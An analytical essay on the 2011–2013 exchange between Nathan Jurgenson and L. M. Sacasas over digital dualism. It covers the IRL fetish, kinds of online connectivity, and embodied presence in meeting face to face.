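# L. M. Sacasas and Nathan Jurgenson on digital dualism

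## Jurgenson's case against digital dualism

Digital dualism is the belief that the digital world is "virtual" and the physical world "real". Nathan Jurgenson, then a graduate student in sociology, coined the term in February 2011 and called the belief a fallacy. He and PJ Rey edited Cyborgology, a group blog that had started in October 2010, and over the next two years its writers used the term against well-known critics of the internet. L. M. (Michael) Sacasas, who wrote the technology blog The Frailest Thing, was one of the people who answered. In *In Pursuit of the Real* (July 2012), the post that opened the exchange, Sacasas introduced himself as an "Arcadian", a critic whose first instinct is to mourn what a technology has taken away. He added that in his better moments he knew how that instinct distorts things.

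Jurgenson built up the position that Sacasas was answering over several posts and one essay, and he changed it as he went.

### The post of February 2011

Jurgenson set out the idea on 24 February 2011 in "Digital Dualism versus Augmented Reality", a post on The Society Pages, the sociology site that hosts Cyborgology. He wrote that phones and social media had forced everybody to form some picture of how the digital relates to the physical. He rejected a common picture, from the film *The Matrix*, in which people leave a real place to enter a simulated one. He preferred a line from his own 2009 post, "digital and material realities dialectically co-construct each other", which means that what happens on a screen shapes what happens off it, and vice versa. His examples were geotagging (attaching a place to a message or photograph), face recognition, the motion-sensing controller of the Wii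 games console, and Facebook.

Jurgenson mostly criticized popular books. He named Sherry Turkle's *Alone Together* first, and Turkle remained the critic he cited most often. He also named Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows*, Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion*, Jaron Lanier's *You Are Not a Gadget*, three other books and the film *The Social Network*. He claimed that all of them complain that people are trading rich face-to-face contact for the trivial contact of Facebook. He thought this complaint came from picturing the digital and the physical as separate, and often as zero-sum, so that any time or energy spent on one is taken from the other.

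Two smaller disputes in the same post illustrate the charge. Critics of "slacktivism" had complained that people were swapping real protest for clicks. Jurgenson granted that most online activism would achieve little by itself, but he argued that it could be powerful alongside organising on the ground, citing the recent uprisings in the Arab world. He also objected to the "cyborg anthropologist" Amber Case's use of Turkle's phrase "second self" for a person's presence online, arguing that it splits one person in two.

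Jurgenson called his own view augmented reality, a name it shares with a display technology. He held that people live in a single reality that is both digital and physical, and that each person has a single self, consisting of a body and a profile "in constant dialogue". For example, a Facebook profile reflects whom someone knows and what they do, and that person may change what they do to have something better to post.

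Jurgenson gave little evidence in the 2011 post. He wrote that research had shown people who use Facebook and similar sites to have more offline interaction, but he named no study, and the only authority he quoted, the sociologist Manuel Castells, offered an opinion without measurements. The finding would also support only half of his case. If Facebook users see more of their friends, then the critics are wrong about how people spend their time, but no survey of friendships could settle whether there is one reality or two.

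In the comments, Jessica Vitak, who studied social network sites, agreed with Jurgenson and offered a historical explanation. She wrote that much of the talk of two worlds went back to research on the text-based multiplayer games of the 1980s and 1990s, whose players could pass as somebody else, whereas Facebook mostly connects people who already know each other. Taylor Dotson, commenting in July 2012, called the whole charge of digital dualism "a total strawman". Dotson had read Turkle, Carr and Morozov and found that none of them described separate worlds. Turkle and Carr argue that digital technology changes how people think and behave when they are away from it, which they could not consistently argue if they believed the two worlds never affected each other.

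Dotson's objection is good, at least against the *Matrix* comparison. A writer who worries that the internet is ruining conversation at dinner already assumes that the internet affects life offline.

### Four positions

Three months later, Jurgenson stopped drawing the contrast so starkly. In a post of 29 October 2012, also on The Society Pages, he admitted that the critique had spread faster than the theory behind it. He was calling Turkle a dualist although she describes how online and offline life interact, and he was arguing for one reality while insisting that the digital and the physical are very different. To resolve these inconsistencies, he divided each side into a strong and a mild form.

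| Position | Realities | Properties of the digital and the physical | Do they interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong digital dualism | Two | Different | No |
| Mild digital dualism | Two | Different | Yes |
| Mild augmented reality | One | Different | Yes |
| Strong augmented reality | One | The same | The question does not arise |

The last cell follows from the one before it, because if the digital and the physical are the same thing, it makes no sense to ask whether they interact. Jurgenson offered the four positions as "ideal types", categories that are useful to think with but that no actual thinker fits perfectly. He now described strong dualism as "largely a straw-argument" that almost nobody holds all the time. He thought strong augmented reality was equally rare and equally mistaken. He remarked that during the protests in Tahrir Square in January 2011, he had been rooting for the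 protesters and not for their phones. He placed himself in mild augmented reality and Turkle in mild dualism, which he said was his usual target.

The main dispute is between the two middle rows, mild dualism and the augmented view, which differ in a single cell. Jurgenson imagined two researchers, one describing two selves in deep dialogue and the other describing one self under two kinds of influence, and conceded that their work might be much the same. The disagreement would then be "merely" ontological and semantic, about what exists and what to call it. But he thought it usually had consequences. Mild dualism allows for moments when the online and offline selves are out of contact, which the augmented view rules out. He also said that mild dualists were far more likely to study Facebook by looking only at the site and ignoring its users' lives.

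Jurgenson relied most on the idea of a zero-sum trade, which he ascribed to both kinds of dualist: "if you are offline, then you are not-online". This is the weak point of his typology, because the idea doesn't follow from his definitions. Someone could believe in two realities and think that people occupy both at once, or believe in one reality and still notice that an evening on Facebook is an evening away from the pub. The second person would be making the same complaint that Jurgenson objected to in 2011, but would not be a dualist by his 2012 definition.

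Jurgenson also made a small mistake in his own example. In an article for *The Economist*, Patrick Lane wrote throughout of digital and physical worlds that interact, then ended with the sentence "The digital and the physical are becoming one." Jurgenson read this as a leap from mild dualism to strong augmented reality. Sarani Rangarajan, whose criticism had already led him to replace "worlds" with "realities" in his definitions that day, pointed out in the comments that Lane might have moved only as far as mild augmented reality. Rangarajan was right by the post's definitions, which allow things to become one reality and keep their different properties.

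### The word "increasingly"

Lane's "becoming" raised a problem that Jurgenson's own wording had created. In 2011 he had written that the digital and physical are "increasingly meshed", that Facebook is "increasingly real" and the physical world "increasingly digital". This suggested that the two had once been separate and were now merging. Nicholas Carr read it that way when he attacked the Cyborgology writers in early 2013, and Jurgenson replied on 1 March that he regretted the word "increasingly". He wrote that digital dualism had always been false, whatever the speed of the network, and that the dualism of the 1990s was easier to understand but "equally false", because various kinds of information have always augmented reality.

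Jurgenson used "information" to mean much more than data on a network. He argued that even a walker on a remote trail experiences the landscape through planned routes, social norms and language, and more recently through the knowledge that there is no phone signal. This argument was not entirely new in 2013. He had written in October 2012 that information of all kinds always runs through the material world, and he admitted that his first post had not been clear about this.

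Dropping the adverb changed the substance of Jurgenson's claim. The 2011 version was at least partly about recent history, and Facebook, geotagging and the Wii were evidence for it. Vitak's point about the older games fits that version because it implies that talk of two worlds was once closer to the truth. Once Jurgenson held that dualism had always been false, these technologies could only illustrate his thesis, and no fact about phones or networks could confirm or refute it.

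That made his position harder to attack but less informative. If language and footpaths augment reality just as Facebook does, then "augmented" no longer identifies anything that happened in the years when people began to worry about their phones. Something plainly did happen, and to describe it Jurgenson had to rely on the column of his typology in which the digital and the physical have different properties. He had written much less about that column than about the number of realities.

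### "The IRL Fetish"

"The IRL Fetish" drew Sacasas into the argument. *The New Inquiry*, an online magazine, published the essay in mid-2012, between the first post and the typology. IRL is internet slang for "in real life". In the essay, Jurgenson was less concerned with what exists than with why people were suddenly so attached to being offline.

Jurgenson began by conceding much to the critics. In a passage that morrick.me's *Online, offline, and the 'need' to share* quoted with approval, he wrote that thoughts, locations, friendships, memories and politics were all moving onto social media. Carr, summarising the essay in Rough Type's *The line between offline and online*, noted that Jurgenson acknowledged an ever deeper "intrusion" of digital media into intimate life.

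He then argued that putting the phone away does not undo the intrusion. In the passage that Elezea (2012) reprinted as the core of the essay, he wrote that "the logic of social media follows us long after we log out". By the same mechanism as in 2011, people who are used to posting what they do come to see what they do as material for posts, even when they have no phone with them. His main example was a beach walk that Turkle had described. He therefore called the idea that people are trading the offline for the online "myopic", because everyday life comes out of the constant mixing of the two, in lines that Jason Griffey quoted on his own site.

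This is the strongest part of the essay, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how many realities there are. But it could also work against Jurgenson. If social media can affect how people experience a walk even when nobody touches a phone, its influence reaches further than its critics feared, and a reader could take that as a reason for more alarm.

Jurgenson then criticized people who log off and write about it. "Author after author pretends to be a lone voice", he complained. He argued that many of them tell the story that everyone else has lost the offline to make their own time-outs look special. He expressed their boast as "I am real. I am the thoughtful human. You are the automaton." *Der IRL-Fetisch* (2012), a note on a German site, quoted the passage at length. Later, on Cyborgology, Jurgenson summarized the fetish as people obsessing over "the real" to show how special and unique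 they are.

This seems true of some articles, but it does little to refute their claims, since a boastful person can still be right about how phones have changed dinner. Carr accused Jurgenson of assigning a superiority complex to practically everyone who separates online from offline experience. Jurgenson denied this, and his essay does limit the claim with the words "for many." He also thought the motive went deeper than vanity. He argued that modern people worry about whether they are authentic, and that the idea of a "virtual" world lets them feel real by comparison when they step out of it.

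He also thought the boasting was badly timed, because writers were mourning the offline just when it had "proliferated and become over-valorized". People still spend plenty of time disconnected, and they value that time more than anyone did before there was an alternative. *The Artist's Lens* (2012) placed this in a longer pattern in which people first test the online world, then immerse themselves in it, then try to limit it, and finally rethink how it relates to the rest of life. On that reading, Jurgenson's essay is about the last stage and how people hide from themselves what they are doing in it.

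Jurgenson's final and boldest claim, in lines that Elezea reprinted, is that the idea of the offline as real and authentic is a recent invention that arose together with the online. He wrote that "there was and is no offline" and that it has always been "a phantom".

These last two steps are hard to reconcile. Jurgenson scolded writers for denying "all the ways we routinely remain disconnected", but he also said that disconnection "isn't really disconnection at all". If the offline never existed, it cannot proliferate. The essay can be made consistent if "offline" has two meanings. One is time without a device, which is plentiful, and the other is a pure realm that the online has never touched, which on his account never existed. But then the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. It is compatible with the ordinary observation that people spend some hours with a phone and some without, and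 it does not settle what life was like before anybody had a reason to call it offline.

The essay spread quickly. According to Patheos' *Can We Really Unplug?*, the journalist Jenna Wortham was especially intrigued by it and wrote a follow-up article titled "The End of the Offline World as We Know It?"

### Different, though not separate

Jurgenson never held that life online and life offline are the same, though readers often thought he did. In one of the first objections to the 2011 post, the sociologist Sang-Hyoun Pahk argued that describing the two as constituting each other seemed to abolish the difference between them. By early May 2011 Jurgenson had offered new wording, which survives in an excerpt on The Society Pages, saying that atoms and bits "have different properties, influence each other, and together create reality". "The IRL Fetish" includes the sentence "the digital and physical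 are not the same", which Jurgenson quoted in reply to Carr in 2013. He added that being on Facebook differs from being in a bar, and that sex between people in the same room differs from sex by text message.

Jurgenson rejected the step from "different" to "less real", and asked who benefits when someone claims to judge which experiences are more real. His colleagues sometimes went further. In January 2013 a Cyborgology writer, in a post on The Society Pages, defined the IRL fetish as "the explicit preference of physical over digital", and in particular the habit of calling the physical more real. The first half of that definition covers anyone who would rather meet a friend than message one, but Jurgenson's own argument does not apply to such a person. He had ended the 2011 post by asking whether a reality augmented by the digital is a good thing, and had said that answering was not his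 job there.

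## Sacasas's replies of 2012: what was lost, and five ways of being online

Sacasas cared most about a question Jurgenson had set aside, whether life is better or worse with the digital mixed in. He published his reply to "The IRL Fetish" on The Frailest Thing on 4 July 2012, and later referred to it as "In Search of the Real". His tone was friendly, and he agreed with nearly everything Jurgenson said about how people now live. He objected mainly to one inference.

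### An Arcadian's objection

The word "Arcadian" comes from an essay W. H. Auden wrote in the late 1940s. He called people Arcadians if they look for truth, goodness and beauty in the past, and Utopians if they look for them in the future. Sacasas offered his own childhood as evidence that he was an Arcadian. As a boy, he and a cousin had mourned the "good old days", meaning summer holidays two or three years earlier. He was about to argue that people had lost something, and with this joke he admitted that he would probably have thought so anyway.

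Sacasas quoted three of Jurgenson's remarks on how deeply social media has entered people's minds, including "the Facebook source code becomes our own code", and commented, "True. True. And, true." He also defended Jurgenson's complaint about self-righteous people who log off. He thought some critics had missed how narrow the complaint was, but noted that showing someone is smug usually requires knowing their intentions.

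Sacasas objected to Jurgenson's claim that people were mourning something that was in fact "proliferating". He reduced the essay to two propositions: that offline experience is proliferating and people enjoy it more than ever, and that online experience permeates offline experience, so the distinction fails. He accepted that the online permeates the offline, but argued that if it now gets into everything, there must be less experience free of it, not more. He suspected that people's awareness of the offline had grown instead, and valuing a kind of experience is different from having it.

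To explain the confusion, he separated two meanings of "offline". The theoretical offline is the concept, which could exist only once there was an online to contrast it with. The absolute offline is the way people experienced life before then, which nobody called offline at the time. In a joke by Nicholas Carr that Sacasas reprinted later that month, a couple are camping in 1972. The woman says how much she loves being offline, and the man asks, "What's offline?" He is experiencing the absolute offline without knowing the concept.

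Given this distinction, Jurgenson's claim that "there was and is no offline" is true of offline as a concept but not as a way of life. The theoretical offline may well be proliferating, but the critics are mourning the absolute offline, for which Sacasas thought the theoretical kind "a poor substitute".

The post ends more gloomily than this argument requires. Sacasas wrote that social media had made people permanently self-conscious, and that those who log off really want "a state of pre-digital innocence", which nobody can get back. Earlier in the post he had called it reasonable to mourn the passing of the older experience and "perhaps even to resist it". These positions aren't quite consistent, because if the digital age rules out naive experience altogether, as he says in his last paragraphs, there is nothing left to defend.

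### The walk on Cape Cod

Jurgenson replied in the comments that Sacasas had captured the spirit of the essay very well, but he denied the contradiction, which he said appears only if one assumes digital dualism. He restated his two claims using Turkle's example of a stroll on Cape Cod without a phone. The first was that people still take such walks, appreciate them more than ever, and use them as "the fuel for social media", although Turkle and those who agree with her think people no longer take them. The second was that the online is still part of such a walk, which these critics consider offline.

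Jurgenson accepted that he was writing about the theoretical offline. He said that there was no absolute offline in 2012, and that critics who tell people to log off almost always mean a short break. He wouldn't call the society of the 1650s offline either, since there was "no line to be off of" and information already mediated people's lives. He thought a critic who likes books and dislikes television merely prefers one form of mediation to another, and he didn't object to critics who admitted this.

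Sacasas agreed that information had always mediated experience but wanted to reserve the word "online" for the digital kind. If all experience is mediated, he argued, the critic's most important job is to record the degrees and varieties of mediation. He still held that there had been a loss, because the walks still happen but are "forever changed", for the reasons Jurgenson had given. Jurgenson granted that "loss" was technically true but preferred "change". Sacasas replied that "change" is more neutral, and that sorting better from worse requires a normative framework, a standard of what is good. The exchange ended there, amicably.

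To test the contradiction, imagine one person walking on the beach in 1980 and another in 2012, both without a phone. Jurgenson would say that both take a phone-free walk, that the walker of 2012 probably values it more, and that neither walk is free of mediation, since even in 1980 guidebooks and nature writing shaped how the walker saw the beach. Sacasas would say that the walker of 1980 doesn't feel disconnected, whereas the walker of 2012 knows what is waiting on the phone at home. If people now took twice as many phone-free walks as they did in 1980, both of Jurgenson's claims could be true, but none of the new walks would be like the walks of 1980.

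Jurgenson's two claims don't contradict each other, but he gave the wrong reason. They are consistent because "offline" means something different in each, which is the ambiguity Sacasas had pointed out. Dualism is irrelevant, and even a convinced dualist could accept both claims. The objection is still right that more phone-free walks are no answer to somebody who misses the older sort. Jurgenson's best reply is that hardly any critic misses it, since all they recommend is an afternoon off, but people often recommend the nearest thing they can get to what they miss.

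### Carr's use of the argument

Carr had already attacked the essay on his blog, Rough Type. He wrote that a thirsty man enjoys a glass of water more than other people do, but that this doesn't mean he is better off for being thirsty. On 4 July he added an update that quoted Sacasas at length and called the argument "clarifying". In Carr's version, people who say "offline" often mean a state that existed before the online arrived and was very different from the present mixture.

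Carr also doubted that offline activity was increasing. Jurgenson replied under the post that he wasn't sure he fully agreed with his own essay, which he had written to provoke. He granted that it contained sweeping statements without evidence, but he maintained that offline activity was increasing, citing vinyl records, film cameras, cycling, camping and research showing that people were meeting face to face more often. Carr answered that "zillions of people" were throwing their film cameras away, and wondered whether Jurgenson's "we" meant Brooklynites.

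Neither man gave figures. When Jurgenson returned to the research, he relied on his 2011 claim about social media users, which compares heavy users with light ones and cannot show that anything is increasing. Another commenter, Kelly Roberts, criticized Jurgenson's habit of treating the many essays about disconnection as a sign that offline life is healthy. Roberts pointed out that twenty years of books mourning the humanities hardly show that Americans are obsessed with the humanities.

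### What the critic loves

Sacasas wrote two more posts that month on what critics of technology are for. A reader had objected to his picture of the critic as a mourner and recommended an essay by the philosopher Don Ihde, who compares critics of technology and science with critics of art and literature. In "What Does the Critic Love?", Sacasas argued that the comparison fails. A music critic loves music, but technology is always a means to something else. A musician who loved the instrument but was indifferent to the music would be very odd. The critic of technology must therefore love something other than technology, perhaps friendship, liberty or the environment, and may mourn or celebrate depending on what technology does to it.

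He then applied this to Jurgenson. *What's Really At Stake When We Debate Technology* quotes the "change" comment and argues that any critic who goes beyond description makes moral judgments, by standards that cannot come from technology itself. Libertarian, Marxist and Roman Catholic critics each judge technology by their own commitments. Sacasas thought people often hide these commitments to look objective, especially in universities, and that some debates would go better if they didn't.

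This is the right way to treat the difference between "loss" and "change". A change is a loss only by some standard, so the two men could agree on every fact about the walk and still choose different words. But this approach also requires Sacasas to say what he himself loves, and "pre-digital innocence" is too vague an answer.

He did better on 13 July with "What Would Thoreau Do?", a reply to the novelist Walter Kirn, who had recommended taking devices into the wilderness. Kirn wrote well outdoors, watched films beside rivers and felt moved to tweet from the trail. Sacasas granted that the contrast between technology and wilderness might be stimulating. But he wrote that some people go into the woods to listen, and that beauty may need time to work on them before they share it. He expected someone to object that Henry David Thoreau had taken a pencil to Walden Pond, and answered that Thoreau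 "didn't string a telegraph wire to the cabin".

Sacasas could accept Jurgenson's point about earlier centuries, since the pencil and the telegraph also mediate experience, and still object to the phone. On this account, a walker in 2012 risks losing a receptive frame of mind, which is a smaller loss than innocence and one that a person might hope to recover.

### Losing oneself in the work

The two men argued again in October, under *Low Tech Practices and Identity* (2012), about hipsters' fondness for old equipment. PJ Rey had explained it as a wish to master one's tools, and Jurgenson as a way of constructing an identity. Sacasas drew on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who distinguishes devices, which people merely use, from "focal things", such as musical instruments, which demand skill and engagement. Sacasas argued that a musician absorbed in playing forgets to perform an identity,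 and he thought the same might be true of an expert programmer.

Jurgenson answered that everyone is a hipster to some degree and that he saw no evidence of a special group outside the performance. Sacasas said he meant moments, not a group of people. When Jurgenson asked what experience could escape the filter of the self, Sacasas replied that a peasant does not perform by ploughing a field. Jurgenson said he had been talking only about modern America and that performances are often unconscious. He agreed that it would be worth studying how much different practices focus the self on itself.

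Sacasas remarked during the debate that it was "oddly analogous" to the one about the IRL fetish. In both, Jurgenson denied that anybody was outside the condition he described, and Sacasas looked for times when it weakened. Sacasas had also changed his position. In July he had called self-consciousness an inescapable feature of the digital age, but now he thought an hour of hard practice could suspend it.

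### Five kinds of connectivity

In another comment, under a post by Sacasas on the integrity of online practices, Jurgenson suggested distinguishing between explicit and implicit connection to describe how the online affects the offline. Sacasas liked the idea but wanted two scales, one for a person's access to the internet and one for how much the internet is on that person's mind. Someone can have a phone within reach and not think of it, or be deep in the woods and planning a tweet. Sacasas cared most about the case of a person disconnected in both ways.

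In *Varieties of Online Experience*, published on 23 November 2012, Sacasas used five scales instead of two and called them a work in progress. The table applies them to an extended version of his example, in which a hiker with a phone but no signal is composing a tweet about a waterfall.

| Connectivity | What it covers | Range | The hiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Access to the internet through a device | No access, then access, then active use | Close to the bottom, with a device but no signal |
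| Existential | Awareness of the online and its influence on thoughts, feelings, motives and actions | From the internet playing no role to preoccupation with it | Close to the top |
| Residual | Habits from online life that persist away from it | None given | Perhaps impatient with the view after half a minute |
| Iconic | Profiles and data that represent a person in their absence | No self-made presence, then forgotten profiles, then active but idle ones, then acting through one now | An active profile, idle for the moment |
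| Ambient | Being online through what other people do | None given | Perhaps a friend has just posted about the trip |

Sacasas said that all the other ways of being online depend on material connectivity. This is true only if the device can be someone else's, because a person who has never owned one can still appear in a friend's post. He chose the word "iconic" because a profile, like a religious icon, both is and is not the person it represents. His clearest example was the dead, whose profiles remain.

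Under existential connectivity Sacasas placed what Jurgenson called the "Facebook Eye", the habit of seeing one's life as material for Facebook. Jurgenson took the idea from photography. In Technoccult's interview *Cyborgologist Nathan Jurgenson* (2013), he explained that photographers develop a "camera eye" and begin to see the world as a potential photo even with no camera raised. On Cyborgology, he argued that people learn this "documentary vision" from social media, which combines the tools for recording with a guaranteed audience. The hiker plainly has it, but a trained way of seeing can operate without any thought of Facebook, so it is residual as much as existential. This is consistent with Sacasas's scheme, since he told a commenter that the categories overlap.

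The scheme improves on "implicit connection", which would lump together the tweet in the hiker's head, the impatience, the idle profile and the friend's post, even though they call for different remedies. Leaving the phone at home changes only the hiker's material connectivity, and nothing the hiker does on the trail will affect what the friend posts. Sacasas drew a similar lesson in reply to a reader named Boaz, who had quit Facebook but still appeared in other people's photographs there. He wrote that people lack complete control over how they are online, but have more control than critics tend to suggest.

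The scheme also clarifies the July argument. Turkle's walker is at zero on the material scale, and Jurgenson's point was that the other four still apply. Being absolutely offline would mean being at zero on all five, which hardly anyone with a profile or a talkative friend could manage in 2012. But Sacasas now allowed for states in which the internet plays no role in a person's awareness, and he did not restrict them to the past. This view is much more hopeful than the end of the July post, and more believable.

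### Noticing that one is offline

Sacasas saw a problem with that zero. A person can check for a signal without affecting it, but someone who notices with pleasure that they haven't thought about the internet all day has just thought about it. "Am I existentially online if I am aware of myself not being online?" he asked, and compared the puzzle to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

A commenter, apparently Jurgenson, called the paradox essential and took it further, arguing that enjoying a hike because it isn't Facebook is "partly what it means to be on facebook". A physicist objected to the analogy with Heisenberg's principle, which concerns two quantities that nobody can know precisely at once, such as position and momentum, whereas Sacasas had a single quantity that changes when measured. Sacasas thought the comparison still sort of worked. The physicist disagreed, but allowed that it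 might be evocative enough to get the meaning across.

The paradox limits what people can observe about themselves, but Jurgenson's version (if it is his) is a broader claim. It applies to a hike that somebody enjoys as a break from Facebook, but not to one on which Facebook never comes to mind. The hiker can realize that evening that they hadn't thought of Facebook all afternoon, but nobody can enjoy being at zero while they are there. Sacasas's theoretical offline has the same structure, because a person needs the idea of the online to value its absence. He returned to the problem in 2014, calling it the disconnection paradox.

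### Being online and being affected by it

Sacasas had written that he was not exactly offering the scheme as a companion to Cyborgology's recent work. The first commenter, a Cyborgology writer, said that it was one. In the commenter's view, Jurgenson had covered theory, the commenter had covered empirical conditions, and Sacasas had now covered experience. The empirical part had appeared ten days earlier in The Society Pages' *Pure Dualism and Pure Integration* (2012). The commenter took the common point to be that online and offline are intertwined but distinct, to a degree that varies, a view Sacasas could already have endorsed in July.

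Another commenter who liked the scheme raised the most serious objection to it, arguing that "connectivity" is different from "being online" and more important. In the commenter's view, nobody can disconnect completely because people are all connected to one another, so ambient connectivity should include every way the online reaches a person through other people. Sacasas's post had mentioned a local Borders bookshop that closed because of competition from online retailers, and a possible partner whose expectations of love come from online habits, but he doubted that such effects should count as being online. He replied that he had relied on an unstated distinction between being online and being affected by the online. He said that how people relate to one another in general was an "impossibly large" question and that he had wanted a smaller one.

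He was right to want a limit, because a scheme that counts a closed bookshop as a way of being online would count nearly everything. But he applied the limit unevenly. By his own definition, residual connectivity is what remains when a person is connected neither materially nor in thought. A shortened attention span, for example, is an effect of the internet just as the closed shop is, so his distinction should exclude it. It remains in the scheme because he also wanted to stay close to experience, and people can notice their own impatience. But that aim fits badly with iconic and ambient connectivity, which he called "the unconscious online" because a person may never learn of them. The same commenter asked about profiles that companies compile on people without their help. Sacasas said he had left these out to stay with experience, and that he was not entirely comfortable about it.

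## The March 2013 post: meeting face to face

Sacasas's five scales could describe how a person is online, but they did not provide a reason to prefer one way of keeping up with a friend to another. On 2 March 2013, a few days after Carr had restarted the dispute, Sacasas offered a reason in *Online/Offline/No Line*, a post on The Frailest Thing. He wrote that people want to be physically in the same place as those they love.

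### Carr, Jurgenson and Bickford

In *Digital dualism denialism*, on Rough Type, Carr argued that Jurgenson's thesis was either banal or unclear. He wrote that nobody denies that reality is both technological and organic, and that nobody thinks online and offline life are as separate as Narnia and Earth. Like Dotson, he objected that the supposed dualists write about how the two mix. That left the two mild positions in Jurgenson's typology, and Carr saw little difference between them, since "one reality" might well contain "different worlds".

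Carr also thought Jurgenson was explaining away something people really feel. He believed they sense a conflict between online and offline life because there is one, and that it grows as online life spreads. He quoted Sacasas's July 2012 argument in support. In the comments, he challenged Jurgenson to show, "citing chapter and verse", where the books on his list treated online and offline as a zero-sum trade. Carr's own book, *The Shallows*, barely mentioned social media.

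Jurgenson answered on 1 March that he and his colleagues didn't deny the tension, since their work was about it. He said that Carr took complaints about technology at face value, whereas he himself had "the audacity to suggest what people say isn't the full story". His explanation was still the one in "The IRL Fetish", that people talk of the "virtual" to feel real themselves. He added that anyone who dismissed this type of argument would also have to dismiss much psychoanalytic and feminist theory. This is a fair defence of looking for hidden reasons, but it doesn't show that people have them in any particular case.

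Tyler Bickford, a scholar of childhood and media, objected from the other side. He sympathized with Jurgenson but thought the phrase "augmented reality" implied two things, a reality and something that augments it. "This is a dualist model!" he wrote. He wanted to stop talking about "reality" and speak of "lots of different stuff". His reasons were partly political. Drawing on Donna Haraway, the theorist of science whose "Cyborg Manifesto" was a key text in this debate, he argued that the idea of an untouched nature belongs with fantasies of authentic selfhood and mastery.

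In a reply of 8 March, Jurgenson conceded to Bickford that nothing is purely digital or purely physical. He promised to drop "augmented reality" if anyone could show that the term had to imply an original reality with something added. "When I say augmented reality, I just mean reality," he wrote. He kept "digital" and "physical" as ideal types because he wanted to be able to say that an email and a paper letter have different properties.

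Six days later he went further in *Digital Dualisms of the Real* (2013), on Cyborgology. He still thought Carr was wrong, but granted that the blog had not been very convincing about what exists. He put that question aside and redefined digital dualism as a tendency to see the digital and the material as "too distinct". This is more plausible than the old definition, but it makes dualism a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much distinctness is too much. Carr had already joked that a dualist seemed to be anyone whose distinctions made the speaker uncomfortable.

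### Red and yellow

Sacasas wrote his post before these concessions. He started by agreeing with Bickford that Jurgenson had not quite escaped dualism, since Jurgenson had admitted that the digital and the physical are not the same. He then doubted whether the debate had reached what rhetoricians call stasis, the point at which both sides know what question they are arguing about. Even as he wrote, he felt he did not fully understand the disagreement. His doubt was justified, because Bickford was mostly asking which words to use and Carr whether to believe people about their own feelings, while Jurgenson was asking both what exists and who gains by calling it real.

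Sacasas accepted that online life is too varied to fit into two categories. But he wrote that "we can't name every leaf", so people need categories and should use them with humility. He compared online and offline to colours on a spectrum. Nobody can say exactly where one colour turns into the next, but it would be absurd to conclude that red is the same as yellow. Similarly, online and offline depend on each other as concepts and often mingle in experience, but people can tell them apart under certain conditions.

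The comparison refutes the claim that blurred things must be identical, but Jurgenson had never made that claim. He quoted the passage on 8 March as a sign that Sacasas agreed with him. The comparison also undercuts Sacasas's opening verdict. If red and yellow can differ without belonging to two realities, then so can the digital and the physical, and Jurgenson's admission did not hurt his argument. The comparison is also limited because colours on a spectrum vary along one dimension, while Sacasas himself had needed five to describe being online.

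Whitney Erin Boesel, a Cyborgology writer, placed Sacasas differently from Jurgenson in *Dude-ly Digital Dualism Debates* (2013). Her main complaint was that both sides had overlooked women's work on the subject, but she also observed that Sacasas ended "on a mild dualist note". Neither she nor Jurgenson was quite right, because the typology sorts people by how many realities they count, and Sacasas wanted to stop counting realities altogether.

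Sacasas next quoted Haraway, who had written that she needed both an account of how all knowledge depends on history and "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". He joked that Bickford might accuse her of an IRL fetish, although the quotation marks around "real" might save her. He took from her the idea that the world resists some of the things people say about it. Alan Jacobs made a similar point in a comment on Jurgenson's reply to Carr, borrowing an example from Umberto Eco: a screwdriver can open a parcel, but nobody should use one to clean an ear. Jacobs asked whether Carr and Jurgenson weren't both right, since words shape how people see the world and the world limits which words will work. Carr replied that he disagreed with everything Jurgenson said.

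### A letter, a call or a visit

Sacasas then asked readers to imagine a loved one, such as a spouse, a brother or an old friend, whom they have not seen for some time. All else being equal, they can send a letter, telephone, text, talk over Skype or meet. He granted that the letter and the call are "real enough", but said he would choose to meet every time and suspected his readers would too. He asked whether this preference came from "a philosophically naive fetishizing of the offline". He wrote that Jurgenson seemed to think so, and quoted the remark about audacity. He suggested that it might be even more audacious to accept that "sometimes there is no subtext". This was a little unfair, because Jurgenson objected to people calling offline life more real, not to their preferring it.

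Sacasas found the preference hard to explain because it seemed self-evident, but if pressed he would point to "the fullness of embodied presence". He then argued that a person who denies any difference between online and offline, in order to avoid digital dualism, tacitly accepts the much older dualism of mind and body. Suppose someone claims that it makes no difference whether two friends talk on Skype or in the same kitchen. Either way, the friends exchange the same words and see and hear each other. But to believe that the call lacks nothing, one has to believe that friendship consists of what passes between two minds, and that bodies merely deliver it.

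Sacasas didn't think this was Jurgenson's view. He thought Bickford's post seemed to imply it, but allowed that he might be misreading it. He was right to be cautious, because according to Jurgenson, Bickford agreed that Facebook differs from a coffee shop and objected only to sorting such differences into "digital" and "physical". The argument therefore refutes a position that neither Jurgenson nor Bickford clearly held.

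Sacasas's argument also needs a small repair, because somebody could deny the difference without ignoring the body, by pointing out that people online still sit in chairs and type with their thumbs. Jenny Davis had made much the same point for Cyborgology in January, in a post on The Society Pages. "We do not have bodies, we are bodies", she wrote, and she classed the old belief that people leave their bodies behind when they go online as strong digital dualism. Davis was accusing dualists of ignoring the body, while Sacasas was accusing people who deny the difference of the same mistake. His argument should rest on the fact that the two bodies in a Skype call don't share a place.

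Sacasas came close to saying so in the comments. Boaz, the reader who had earlier told him about quitting Facebook, disliked hearing people defend in-person conversation as "high bandwidth", as if it were only a faster signal. He found "embodied presence" only slightly better and wanted to start from the value of places. Someone who visits a friend's home, for example, joins that friend's daily routine in a way that someone who phones doesn't. Sacasas answered that embodied presence already covers this, because people inhabit a place through their bodies, and he named Maurice Merleau-Ponty as the thinker these discussions most needed. Merleau-Ponty, a mid-twentieth-century French philosopher, held that the body is a person's means of perceiving and acting, not an object that the mind owns and steers. Someone reaching for a cup doesn't first work out where their hand is, because the body already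 has a practical grasp of the things around it.

This makes the case for meeting stronger. A good enough video link would eventually remove any advantage in bandwidth, but it still wouldn't give two people a shared place in which both can act.

### Motives and subtext

Jurgenson commented that he couldn't imagine a scenario without subtext. Sacasas repeated his own scenario and separated subtext from motive. His motive for visiting would be love. By subtext he meant the unacknowledged psychological, economic or gendered factor that critical theorists look for as the true cause of an act. The distinction helps, but it can't prove that there is no hidden factor. Jurgenson didn't name one for the visit.

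Sacasas had ended his post by agreeing with Bickford that the word "real" should be dropped. Jurgenson agreed in principle but thought it would be difficult. He was happy to grant "equal 'reality'" to a Facebook profile and a mountain. Carr wanted to give up "reality" but hesitated over "real". If someone told him that offline life felt more real to them, or that online life did, he would take them at their word.

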